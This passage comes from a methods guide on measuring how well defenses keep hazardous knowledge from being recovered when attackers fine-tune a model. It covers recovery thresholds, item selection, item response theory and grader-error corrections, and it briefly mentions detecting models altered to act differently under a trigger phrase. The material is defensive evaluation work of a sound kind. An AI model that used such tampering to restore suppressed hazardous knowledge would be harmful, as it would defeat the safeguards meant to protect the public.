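A defense that slows the attack flattens the curve, which makes the count less certain and the recovery time harder to measure than for a weak defense.

Frequent testing adds a bias because the tester stops at the first score that reaches the threshold. Each test is another chance for a lucky result, as with each additional attack in the previous example. If the model answers the 50 items afresh every 100 steps, and two thirds of the variance comes from the answers, the first score of 30% or more comes on average at around step 1,550, about 450 steps too early. Asking each item several times reduces this bias, as does fitting a smooth curve through all the scores and finding where it crosses the threshold. Neither method corrects for a set that happens to contain easy items, which shifts the entire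 curve.

Published counts rarely come with a confidence interval. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) counts a planted secret as recovered when the model's probability of completing it exceeds 90%. With four different edits meant to suppress the secret, recovery took one, two, three and three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. Each figure is a single count, so ranking the edits by them would be risky. The study's main conclusion, that none of the edits makes the secret hard to restore, doesn't depend on these small differences.

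Many runs end before the model recovers. If an attack stops at 10,000 steps without crossing the threshold, the tester knows only that recovery takes longer than that, a result statisticians call censored. Counting the run as 10,000 in an average would understate how long the defense lasts, and leaving the run out would usually understate this even more. It is better to report the share of runs in which the model has recovered by 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues compare earlier studies by the longest attack each one tested. That comparison needs no threshold, but it reflects the testers' effort as well as the strength of the defense.

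The simplest alternative is to choose a few step counts in advance and compare the scores at those points, using the methods for ordinary scores. Another is to average over the whole recovery curve. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests each model after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, rescales the results so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, and takes the area under the curve. Every test contributes, so one lucky score has limited influence. However, the chosen spacing gives the first step as much weight as the last 32, which favors defenses that delay recovery briefly at the start.

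The study used this measure to compare a removal method with and without an added training objective, over three training seeds. The areas were 0.310, 0.352 and 0.324 without the objective and 0.241, 0.218 and 0.224 with it, an average reduction of 0.101. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 0.02 to 0.18, so the objective probably helps, but with only three seeds the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The study could also measure the probability the model assigned to each known answer, which avoids the noise of generated answers. A tester with a private open-ended set has the weights and could do the same with the reference answers, but the result would depend on their exact wording, and a model can explain a failed experiment correctly using many different wordings.

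## How question difficulty changes what a set can detect

An item helps tell two defenses apart only if the tampered models can differ on it. An item that every tampered model fails, or every one passes, doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The sample sizes in the previous sections were calculated as if all items were equally useful.

### Floor and ceiling items

In a hypothetical set of 60 items, every tampered model fails the same 25 (floor items) and passes the same 15 (ceiling items). All scores lie between 25% and 58%, and only the remaining 20 items can distinguish two defenses. A 15-point difference on the full set is nine items, or 45 points on those 20. For example, one model might get 3 of the 20 right and the other 12, for overall scores of 30% and 45%.

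Suppose a defense lowers the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points on every item that can change. If only 20 of a set's 60 items can change, the overall score falls by 5 points. With 30% of the changeable items discordant, McNemar's test has about 57% power when all 60 items can change and about 20% when only 20 can. The other 40 items are never discordant, so they don't affect the test.

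Floor and ceiling items still matter for a single score. If the tester wants to know what share of the experts' questions a tampered model can answer, 25 failures count toward that share like any other results.

Refusals can also keep a model's score at the bottom of the scale, whatever the difficulty of the questions, as happened with the released gpt-oss. After further training, the same model scored above the human expert baseline on the long-form questions, where Wallace and colleagues found it within noise of all three rival open-weight models. On TroubleshootingBench, it still scored below the experts but significantly above those rivals. The long-form questions may have become too easy to separate these models, but the two sets also test different skills, so difficulty isn't the only possible explanation.

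### Keeping only the items the undefended model got right

A defense can't remove knowledge that the model never had, so a tester might try to remove the floor items by keeping only the questions that the undefended model answered correctly. But some of those correct answers were lucky, and the model won't repeat all of them.

Let $x$ again be the model's chance of answering an item correctly, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. If the tester keeps an item after one correct answer, items with a high $x$ are more likely to stay in the set. The same untouched model's expected score on a second attempt at the selected items is

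$$\frac{\text{E}[x^2]}{\text{E}[x]}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The model scored 100% on these items when the tester selected them and scores about 67% on the retest. A third of its capability seems to have disappeared although nobody has applied a defense. Requiring several correct answers reduces the error but discards more items:

| Correct answers required | Share of items kept | Score of the same model on a retest |
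|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 of 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 of 4 | 20% | 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 9% | 92% |

If a model's chances of answering the questions in a 60-item set correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, keeping only the questions it gets right in four out of four attempts leaves about 12. On a retest, the model would be expected to get about five-sixths of those right, so its capability would seem to have fallen by a sixth even if it hadn't changed.

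When questions are selected based on one answer, the drop equals the answer variance divided by the original score. The earlier invented model, with a score of 30% and an answer variance of 0.07, would score about 77% on the retest, a drop of 23 points. A model that gave the same answer every time would show no drop.

If a tester keeps only the items that a defended model failed before the attack, an ineffective attack can look effective. With an even spread of difficulty, the defended model would get a third of those items right on a second attempt without any attack, so an attack that did nothing would appear to recover a third of the missing knowledge.

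The tester can correct for this by running the undefended model again on the selected items and using the new score as the baseline. Suppose that score is 67%, and a defense halves the model's chance of answering each item correctly. The defended model then scores about 33%, so the tester correctly finds that the defense removed half of the knowledge. With an assumed baseline of 100%, the defense would seem to have removed two thirds. If the tester selected items using one attack run on the undefended model, the new baseline should come from another attack run, because the first tampered model may have learned some of those items by luck.

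### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, describes which items are useful for which models. The two-parameter version gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Discrimination measures how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. Low discrimination can mean that the question is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong, since strong models then do little better than weak ones.

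The item's Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about the model's ability:

$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P).$$

The information is greatest, at $a^2/4$, when difficulty matches ability. It falls on both sides, and falls faster for items with high discrimination:

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information, $a=1$ | Information, $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
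| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An item with high discrimination is a good choice only if the tester knows roughly how capable the models will be. When a model's ability is two units from the items' difficulty, the item with lower discrimination is already more informative.

If the items are independent given ability, the standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of their summed information. Twenty items with $a=1$ and difficulty equal to the model's ability give a standard error of 0.45. Sixty items with $a=1$ and difficulty three units above the model's ability give 0.61, so the smaller set is more precise.

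The formula also shows that the items that best separate two defenses have a difficulty between the abilities of the two tampered models. Suppose those abilities are −1 and 0, and all items have a discrimination of 1. On an item of difficulty −0.5, the models have a 38% and a 62% chance of answering correctly. On an item of difficulty 3, the chances are 2% and 5%.

Models with the same total score can have different ability estimates. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first had done better on the harder items, which were also the more discriminating ones. The paper uses a version of item response theory with a third parameter for lucky guesses. In the two-parameter version, difficulty alone can't cause such a gap, because when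 two models answer the same items, the one whose correct answers have the higher total discrimination gets the higher ability estimate.

### Shorter versions of public benchmarks

Several groups have used these formulas to shorten large benchmarks. They first estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item from many models' results. An adaptive test then gives a new model one item at a time, updates the ability estimate after each answer, and picks the next item with the most information at the new estimate.

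Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated their items on 102 models and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With 10 items per benchmark, the prediction was wrong by an average of 10.1 places for their adaptive test and 20.0 for a random selection. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. The adaptive test also largely avoided questions with wrong reference answers. An adaptive selection of 100 items from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, included an average of 0.01 such questions, compared with 0.75 for a random one.

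Li and colleagues' method needed an average of only 41 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items to estimate a model's full score, and its estimates were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 points for an estimate from 100 random items. However, calibrating the method required results from more than 3,000 models.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) included the WMDP biology questions, the closest of its tests to a private hazard set. The study used 29 models and repeatedly held out 10 for testing. Ranking the held-out models on 78 adaptively chosen items out of 1,273 gave a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on the full benchmark, compared with 0.86 for 78 random items. With 234 items, the correlation was 0.92 for adaptive selection and 0.91 for random selection.

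*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), the largest study of safety benchmarks, covered eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. It also found that the benefit of choosing items carefully shrank quickly as the number of items grew. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items, the advantage was 4% to 21%. By 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

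Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, question whether the choice of items matters much. They compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks. One of the best methods picked the items at random and predicted the score with a regression fitted to other models' results. It reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 results. But when the new models were better than those used for calibration, most of the 11 methods did no better than the simple average.

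### Why the savings may not carry over to private sets

A private set of 60 items is already down to about the size at which careful selection stops helping. An adaptive test reduces the number of answers to collect and grade, but experts still have to write all the items first. Spagliardi and colleagues say that calibration may not be worth the effort for a small set or a single evaluation. It is more worthwhile when human grading is expensive and the owner will use the set on many models.

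The number of models is a bigger obstacle. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and estimated each item's discrimination separately in each half. The 25 items that looked best in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Each half had far more models than most private sets have ever been tested on.

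With very few models, an item that measures nothing can appear to separate strong models from weak ones. Suppose six models of known rank answer an item at random, each with a 50% chance of success. There are 64 possible patterns of results, and in five of them the stronger models all pass and the weaker ones all fail. In a set of 60 such items, about five would appear to separate the models perfectly.

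Tampering adds a further problem because difficulty estimates depend on the models used to produce them. None of these studies applied estimates from ordinary models to defended and tampered ones. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary models that differ from those used for calibration. Li and colleagues calibrated the items in one science benchmark on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested the calibration on later models. The average error in the predicted score was about 4.5 points, compared with a little over 3 when old and new models were mixed. That is a modest loss, but a defense that removes one subject from the training data could change difficulty much more selectively, making questions on that subject hard for the defended model even if they are easy for most others.

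An adaptive test could underestimate such a model. After the model fails an easy question on the missing subject, the test lowers its ability estimate and selects still easier questions. The test may then stop before reaching hard questions on other subjects that the model could have answered.

Unusual patterns of passes and failures can also reveal that a model has been altered. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed some models to be extremely cautious only in one category of requests, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for patterns that would be improbable at the model's estimated ability. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, they caught at least 80% of the altered ones. A defense that removes one subject might leave a similar trace, but they didn't test this.

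For a typical private set, giving every item to every model is safer than relying on a fitted statistical model. The theory still helps decide which items to write, because it implies that many should have a difficulty near the expected ability of the tampered models.

### When the average hides what a defense does

Suppose 20 of 60 items each depend on one rare fact, and the other 40 need only common knowledge and reasoning. In this invented example, a defense removes the rare facts and leaves the model's reasoning intact:

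| | Rare facts (20 items) | General reasoning (40 items) | All 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, after the attack | 9 right | 24 right | 55% |
| Defended model, after the attack | 1 right | 24 right | 42% |

Another defense could produce the same score of 42% by weakening both kinds of knowledge slightly, with 7 right answers on the rare facts and 18 on the reasoning items. The average score can't distinguish the two defenses, even though they leave an attacker in different positions. Rare facts may be in a published paper that the model can look up, and Wallace and colleagues note that web browsing has substantially improved scores on biology risk tests. A model that can't reason about a failed experiment may gain less from a search engine.

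The average can also miss the effect altogether. Suppose the defended model loses eight of the rare-fact items and gains none, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.008. On the reasoning items, each model gets five right that the other misses, so their scores are equal. The split for the whole set is then 13 to 5, and the exact p-value is 0.10. The ten discordant reasoning items add noise that obscures the clear result on the rare-fact items.

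Splitting the set helps in this case because the defense has a large effect on one group of items. If the defense has a similar effect on all items, splitting mostly reduces precision. With 60 items in three difficulty bands of 20, each band's standard error is 1.7 times that of the whole set. If a model gets half the items right, the Wilson interval is 38% to 62% for all 60 items and 30% to 70% for one band. In a paired comparison near 50%, where the difference on an item has a variance of about 0.25, the minimum detectable difference rises from about 19 points for the whole set to more than 35 for one band.

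Showing that a defense affects one band more than another takes even more items, because the tester has to subtract one noisy difference from another. With two bands of 30 items, the standard error of this contrast is twice that of the overall difference. Detecting a 20-point contrast therefore takes about four times as many items as detecting a 20-point overall difference.

The tester should define the bands before the comparison and correct for testing several of them. The tester must also sort the items using information from outside the comparison, such as expert ratings or other models' results. If an item goes in the easy band because the undefended model got it right once, luck distorts the results in the same way as before. With an even spread of difficulty, a second run of the same model would score 67% on the "easy" items and 33% on the "hard" ones. A defense with no effect would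 then seem to remove knowledge of easy items and add knowledge of hard ones.

### A pilot for choosing the items

A pilot can find out which items are likely to separate the models before the main test begins. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. Experts write more items than the final set needs, for example 90 for a set of 60. They label each one by subject and by whether it depends on a rare fact.
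2. The tester makes spare attack runs on the undefended model and on each of two defended models. The main test won't use these tampered models.
3. Each of the three tampered models answers every item four times.
4. The tester sorts the items into those with no correct answers, those with only correct answers, and those in between.
5. The final set includes most of the items in between, plus a random sample of the hardest and easiest items.
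6. The tester fixes the list, sets the pilot answers aside, and runs every model again, including the undefended one.

Suppose that in a pilot of 90 items, 35 get no correct answers, 15 get only correct ones, and 40 lie in between. The tester builds a set of 60 from all 40 of the items in between, 12 of the hardest, and 8 of the easiest. A random choice of 60 would have included only about 27 of the items in between. If the defenses differ by 15 points on those items and 30% of them are discordant, using the pilot to choose items raises the power from about 29% to 41%, but it can't replace a larger set.

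Four answers from each model may not be enough to classify an item correctly. If the true chance of success is 10% for all three models, the item will get no correct answers in 28% of pilots. For this reason, and because a later attack might be stronger, the final set needs some items that seemed impossible in the pilot. These items also help reveal a grader that passes wrong answers, an error that matters most when scores are very low. The easiest items can show whether an attack has damaged the model so badly that it fails everything.

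The choice of questions should depend on the average success rate across the pilot models, not on which defense did better on each question. Otherwise the tester could fill the set with questions that favor one defense, and collecting new answers would not remove that bias. The filters Li and colleagues used for their item pool are also unsuitable here, because they dropped items that hardly separated strong models from weak ones, and three models provide almost no evidence of which items those are.

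The pilot produces 1,080 answers, which would take an expert 90 hours to grade at five minutes each. An automated grader may be good enough at this stage, since a few misclassified items make the final set less efficient but do not bias the fresh comparison. The answers can also help estimate the variances needed to plan the main test.

### Sensitivity and real hazard

Choosing items because they separate models makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of hazard, since a tester who keeps mainly medium-difficulty items has partly determined the score in advance. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that adaptively chosen subsets may no longer represent the full benchmark. Li and colleagues also warn that shortened tests can overemphasize narrow skills unless the designer controls the mix of subjects.

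In a hazard set, the items that no model can answer may include the most serious ones. If a tester drops them, the set will not detect a later attack that recovers that knowledge. An item that separates two defenses well might cover knowledge of little use to an attacker.

Weighting can correct part of the distortion. In the pilot example, suppose a tampered model gets none of the 12 hardest items right, all 8 of the easiest, and 18 of the 40 in between. The plain score is 26 out of 60, or 43%. If each group counts according to its share of the original 90 items, the score is

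$$\frac{35\times0+15\times1+40\times0.45}{90}\approx37\%.$$

The weighted score estimates what the model would have scored on all 90 items. The estimate is uncertain for the hardest group because 12 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. A rate of 22% would add almost 9 points to the total.

A tester who only wants to know which of two defenses is better can use the unweighted score, as long as both models answer the same items. A developer who promises to keep the recovered score below a limit needs the weighted score, with enough of the hardest items to support the promise. Neither score measures how much harm a correct answer could cause. Experts could weight each item by that harm, ideally before they see which models can answer it.

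## How grading errors change the result

The calculations so far assume that every grade is right. In practice, a grader will sometimes fail a correct answer or pass an incorrect one. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly correct answers that the grader marks as correct, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly incorrect answers that the grader marks as incorrect. If a tampered model's true score is $\theta$, the grader will on average report a score of

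$$p=\text{Se}\cdot\theta+(1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta).$$

The first term counts the correct answers that pass, and the second counts the incorrect answers that pass.

### Random errors shrink the difference

Suppose a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, whichever model wrote the answers. The reported score is then $0.8\,\theta+0.1$ on average. In the running example, the true scores are 25% with defense A and 40% with defense B, so the grader reports 30% and 42% on average. Any true difference shrinks to 80% of its size, so the 15-point difference becomes 12 points.

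A smaller difference takes more items to detect. On separate sets, the short sample-size formula now gives about 248 items per defense instead of about 150. A tester who uses 50 items per defense has a 24% chance of detecting the difference, down from 36%. A grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity would reduce the requirement to about 190 items per defense.

Pairing helps less when there are grading errors, because asking both models the same questions cancels differences in difficulty but not independent grading mistakes. If the grader errs independently on the two answers to an item, exactly one grade will be wrong on 18% of the items. The share of items on which the two models' grades differ rises from 30% to about 37%, and the tester needs about 200 shared items instead of 103.

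Some grading errors come from the item itself. If its reference answer is wrong, for example, the grader will fail every correct answer to that item. Adding more items will average out such errors, but collecting more answers per item won't.

### False passes at low scores

After a successful defense, most answers are incorrect, so the grader's specificity matters far more than its sensitivity. If a tampered model has a true score of 2% and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, correct answers add 1.8 points to the reported score and incorrect answers add 4.9. The reported score is then 6.7%, more than three times the true score, and nearly three quarters of the answers marked correct are actually wrong.

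If the grader wrongly passes 5% of incorrect answers, a model that knew nothing would get at least one pass on 50 items in 92% of studies (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 50). Two or three passes are therefore weak evidence that an attack recovered anything. An expert can recheck every pass, which takes little time when there are three or four. The tester has to do this for every model in the comparison, because rechecking only one model's passes would hold that model to a stricter standard than the others.

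Grading errors don't always raise the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the reported score is too high on average when the true score is below

$$\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{(1-\text{Sp})+(1-\text{Se})}$$

and too low when it is above. For the grader in this example, the crossover is at 33%. If an undefended model's true score is 60%, the grader reports 56%, so the gap between it and the defended model shrinks from 58 points to about 49. Equal grading errors therefore tend to make an effective defense look weaker than it is.

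### When the grader is less accurate on one defense's answers

Grading errors are more misleading when their rates depend on the defense. Suppose defenses A and B are equally good, and the tampered model from each has a true score of 20%. The grader's sensitivity is 90% for both models, but its specificity is 95% on answers from A's model and 85% on answers from B's. The reported scores are then 22% and 30%, so the defenses appear to differ by 8 percentage points.

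Adding items makes this worse, because the test becomes more certain of a difference that exists only in the grades:

| Items per defense, separate sets | Chance of a false "significant" difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | 15% |
| 200 | 45% |
| 500 | 82% |

Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. If the true scores are 25% for defense A and 40% for defense B, and the grader has the lower specificity on defense A's answers instead, the measured scores are about 34% and 39%. This shrinks defense A's advantage from 15 percentage points to about 5.

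In tests of defenses, graders may make more errors on some models than on others. A model defended by circuit breaking might produce garbled text on hazardous subjects, which anyone can mark as incorrect, while a model trained on filtered data might make fluent, plausible mistakes that only a careful expert would catch. This is a conjecture, but graders' error rates do vary in other settings. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had a language model judge whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. Compared with human labels, the judge was wrong on 2% of the films and 22% of the toys.

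A model grader's accuracy can also depend on which model it is grading. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used GPT-4o-mini to predict whether people had preferred Claude Opus 4's response or another chatbot's. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 74% when the other chatbot was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44% when it was Qwen3-235B. Each estimate comes from only about 25 labels, so part of the gap could be chance. Predicting a preference is also harder than checking an answer against a reference.

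Answer length is a known source of unequal errors. Arawjo simulated a 60-item comparison of two prompts with a judge that gave longer answers higher scores. The new prompt raised the true quality of the answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened them, and the judge scored it 0.08 points below the old one. For the same reason, a defense that leads a model to write shorter answers could look better than it is.

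### Strict and lenient graders

Human experts also grade differently, even with the same rubric. Suppose a strict expert passes 85% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones, while a lenient expert passes 95% and 15% (invented figures). The strict expert grades all of defense A's answers, and the lenient expert grades all of defense B's. If both have a true score of 30%, the reported scores are about 28% for A and 39% for B.

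A better division of labor, which takes no extra time, is for each expert to grade both models' answers to a different half of the items. Both reported scores are then about 33%, because each expert's strictness or leniency affects both models equally. The tester can also compare the average scores the experts gave to see how far their standards differ, although with few items, part of the difference in averages will reflect which items each expert graded.

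The experts shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. The tester can remove the model names, shuffle the answers and give each expert the two answers to an item in random order. *Large Language Models for Education* (2025) compared a model's answers with those of human teaching assistants in a graduate chemical biology course, and three reviewers separately graded each response without knowing its source. Blinding is incomplete if a defense gives the answers a recognizable style, such as broken sentences, but it still removes the effect of a label such as "defended."

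Experts who check a model grader shouldn't see its verdicts either, because the verdicts may influence their labels. Ravikumar's labeling form displayed the judge's verdict. When the annotator relabeled 59 items with the verdict hidden, 94.9% of the labels stayed the same. However, the second form also offered some different catalog entries, and Ravikumar calculates that the check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

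A model grader's severity depends heavily on its instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) tested model graders on a computer vision exam worth 35 marks. After a short instruction to be strict was added, 14 of 17 open-weight models differed from the human grades by at least 8 marks on average, and three of those 14 stopped grading altogether. Two laboratories that use the same rubric and grading model but different prompts could therefore report very different scores. They can measure how much of a gap comes from severity by having both graders score some of the same answers.

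Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 graded examples, after which harsh instructions hardly changed the grades the models gave. No private hazard set has that many expert-graded answers available for training, so using the same grading prompt for all defenses is a more realistic precaution.

### How often experts and model graders agree

Agreement figures for hazard questions are hard to find. One biosecurity expert checked how well the model o1-preview graded the long-form gpt-oss answers, and OpenAI then adjusted the rubric and the grader. OpenAI's description of this check includes no agreement figure, and a single expert's grades can't show how much experts would disagree with each other. If a tester measures agreement on the same answers used to make such adjustments, the grader will look better than it would on new answers. Arawjo compares this to p-hacking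 and recommends separate answers for tuning and validation.

Agreement between graders in other subjects gives a rough idea of what to expect. Short factual answers are easy to grade. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labeled 400 such answers by comparing them with reference answers. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.95, on a scale where 0 means two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. The model grader's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other.

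Agreement is lower when answers need more interpretation. In a test of reasoning from *Watson & Holmes* (2026), five people independently graded the same open answers, and pairs of them gave identical grades 88.6% of the time on average. The best of five prompts for GPT-4.1 matched the human grades 87.4% of the time. On the computer vision exam, two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The best of 171 combinations of model and prompt had an average error of 1.64 marks, although picking the best of so many makes the error look slightly smaller than it is.

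The closest figures to a biology hazard set come from *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), which studied a university bioinformatics course. Model graders were 80% to 90% accurate on open-ended questions compared with teaching assistants. Most showed no consistent bias on those questions overall, but most were significantly more generous than the teaching assistants on difficult ones. This generosity is a problem when testing a defense, because a defended model will get most difficult questions wrong and a generous grader will pass some of those answers.

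A rubric can also be reliable on some criteria but not others. *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025) compares a model grader with two experts on explanations in a logic course, scored out of 4. The model's scores for consistency and clarity were close to the experts'. On whether an explanation identified the right intermediate goal, the model gave an average score of 2.47 and the experts gave 1.66. Total rubric scores can hide a gap like this, so the tester should check agreement on each criterion.

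### Why high agreement is not enough

A high agreement rate can mean little when most answers are incorrect. If a model's true score is 5%, a grader that fails every answer agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time. Likewise, when most answers are correct, a grader can look accurate by passing nearly everything. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate at judging GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have done almost as well.

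Two experts can agree because they make the same mistake, for instance by following a rubric that leaves out a valid solution. Conversely, two experts who are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on only 82% of right-or-wrong grades. A tester should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, measured against the judgment the experts reach after discussing their disagreements.

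A grader's net bias at one score doesn't carry over to other scores either. Ravikumar's judge wrongly rejected 16 of 201 titles and wrongly accepted 8, so the share it accepted was only 4 points too low. Those counts imply a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 89%. About 64% of the titles were actually in the catalog. If only 5% had been, the same error rates would have produced a score of about 15%, 10 points too high.

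Arawjo's simulations show that the risk of false alarms can be high even when agreement is high. He simulated judges with various biases and amounts of random noise, applied ordinary significance tests to their scores, and counted how often the tests found a difference between equal conditions. On rating scales such as 1 to 5, false alarms were most common when standard measures of agreement were around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often describe as almost perfect. The false alarm rate fell to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

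A plausible explanation is that low random noise helps a judge agree with people but also makes a small bias toward one condition easy to detect as a "significant" difference. With right-or-wrong grades, higher kappa did mean fewer false alarms, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce them about 37% of the time. The simulated biases were deliberately severe, so 37% is not a forecast for a typical hazard set. Still, a high agreement figure doesn't justify skipping the corrections below.

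### Correcting a score for known error rates

If the tester knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the formula at the start of this section can run backward, from the reported score to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In an invented example, it takes four steps:

1. Experts grade a sample of answers and find 30 correct and 30 incorrect ones.
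2. The model grader grades the same 60 answers. It passes 27 of the correct ones and fails 27 of the incorrect ones, so its estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.
3. The model grader grades a tampered model's answers to 100 other items and passes 30 of them.
4. The tester solves the formula for the true score:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}=\frac{0.30+0.90-1}{0.90+0.90-1}=25\%.$$

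The interval has to allow for chance in the 100 new items and in the 60 expert grades. With $n$ graded items, $m_1$ expert-confirmed correct answers and $m_0$ expert-confirmed incorrect ones, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}.$$

Here it is 7.9 points. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, much as the Agresti-Coull interval does. The adjusted version gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 40%. If experts had graded all 100 answers themselves and passed 25, the Wilson interval would have been 18% to 34%.

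Having the model grader score more items would narrow the interval, but even with unlimited items, the standard error in this example would be 5.4 points, because the 60 expert grades leave the error rates uncertain. At low scores, uncertainty about specificity contributes most to the standard error, so the interval is narrower if experts confirm more incorrect answers than correct ones. For a reported score of 30% and equal error rates, the best ratio of incorrect to correct answers is about 7 to 3.

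The correction works when there are enough expert labels. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test answers and 200 expert labels, intervals around the corrected scores contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected scores almost never did.

#### Collapse with few labels

The correction can give impossible results when few labels support it. Suppose a grader passes 2 of 50 answers, and experts find that it wrongly passed 1 of 20 incorrect ones. The estimated specificity is 95%, which would predict more than 2 false passes if all 50 answers were incorrect. With 90% sensitivity, the corrected score is −1.2%. The tester can report this as zero, but that isn't evidence that the model can't answer any of the questions correctly, because 20 labels are compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

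Ravikumar ran into this problem with real data. Only three of the labeled film titles were truly missing from the catalog, so the estimate of how well the judge recognized missing titles depended on those three. The correction pushed the rate of invented titles below zero for three of the four models, and Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

A weak grader also makes the result unstable, because the formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, which measures how well the grader separates correct from incorrect answers. When Se and Sp are both 60%, the divisor is 0.2, so any error in the numerator becomes five times as large.

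In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true score and the grader's error rates together, restricting each error rate to a range that is plausible given the expert labels. This prevents extreme corrections but adds a small bias. In their tests, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% against the strongest alternative when they also treated the grader's confident and unconfident verdicts separately. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but gains of this size can't make up for having only three labels of one kind.

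#### When experts alone do better

Experts could instead use the same time to grade the tampered model's answers directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than direct grading with the same number of expert labels, assuming the model grader can score unlimited answers. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true score is between 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range widens to about 6% to 94%. If both are below about 85%, the correction is never more precise. Direct expert grading is therefore usually better for a defense that holds recovered scores to a few percent.

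Published comparisons support the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues tested each of eight models with seven others as judges, for 56 pairs. The correction would have saved expert labels in only 6 pairs on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. Both benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the figures may differ for open-ended answers. Private sets are also at a disadvantage because a set of 70 items can't supply unlimited independent answers, as the theory assumes.

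The correction is more worthwhile when one set of expert labels can be used for many tampered models. A tester with three defenses and several attack runs for each might have experts label answers once, then use those labels to correct every score, if the grader's error rates are the same for all the models.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't need the model grader's sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the grader's average is from the experts' on a random sample of answers, then shifts the grader's average on the remaining answers by that amount.

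Suppose a private set has 200 items and experts grade a random 50 of a tampered model's answers (invented figures). The experts pass 26% of the 50, while the model grader passes 32% of the same answers, which is 6 points too high. The grader passes 30% of the other 150 answers, and subtracting the 6 points gives a corrected score of 24%.

A tuned version of the method relies on the grader only as far as the grader is useful. The model grader rated the 50 sampled answers slightly better than the other 150 (32% against 30%), so the tuned version subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of this 2-point gap from the experts' 26%. A useless grader would get a $\lambda$ near 0, which leaves the experts' result almost unchanged, and a $\lambda$ of 1 would give the basic method's 24%.

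#### What the grader adds to the expert labels

The benefit depends on $r^2$, the squared correlation between the grader's and the experts' grades. The corrected score is as precise as if the experts had graded more answers, by a factor of

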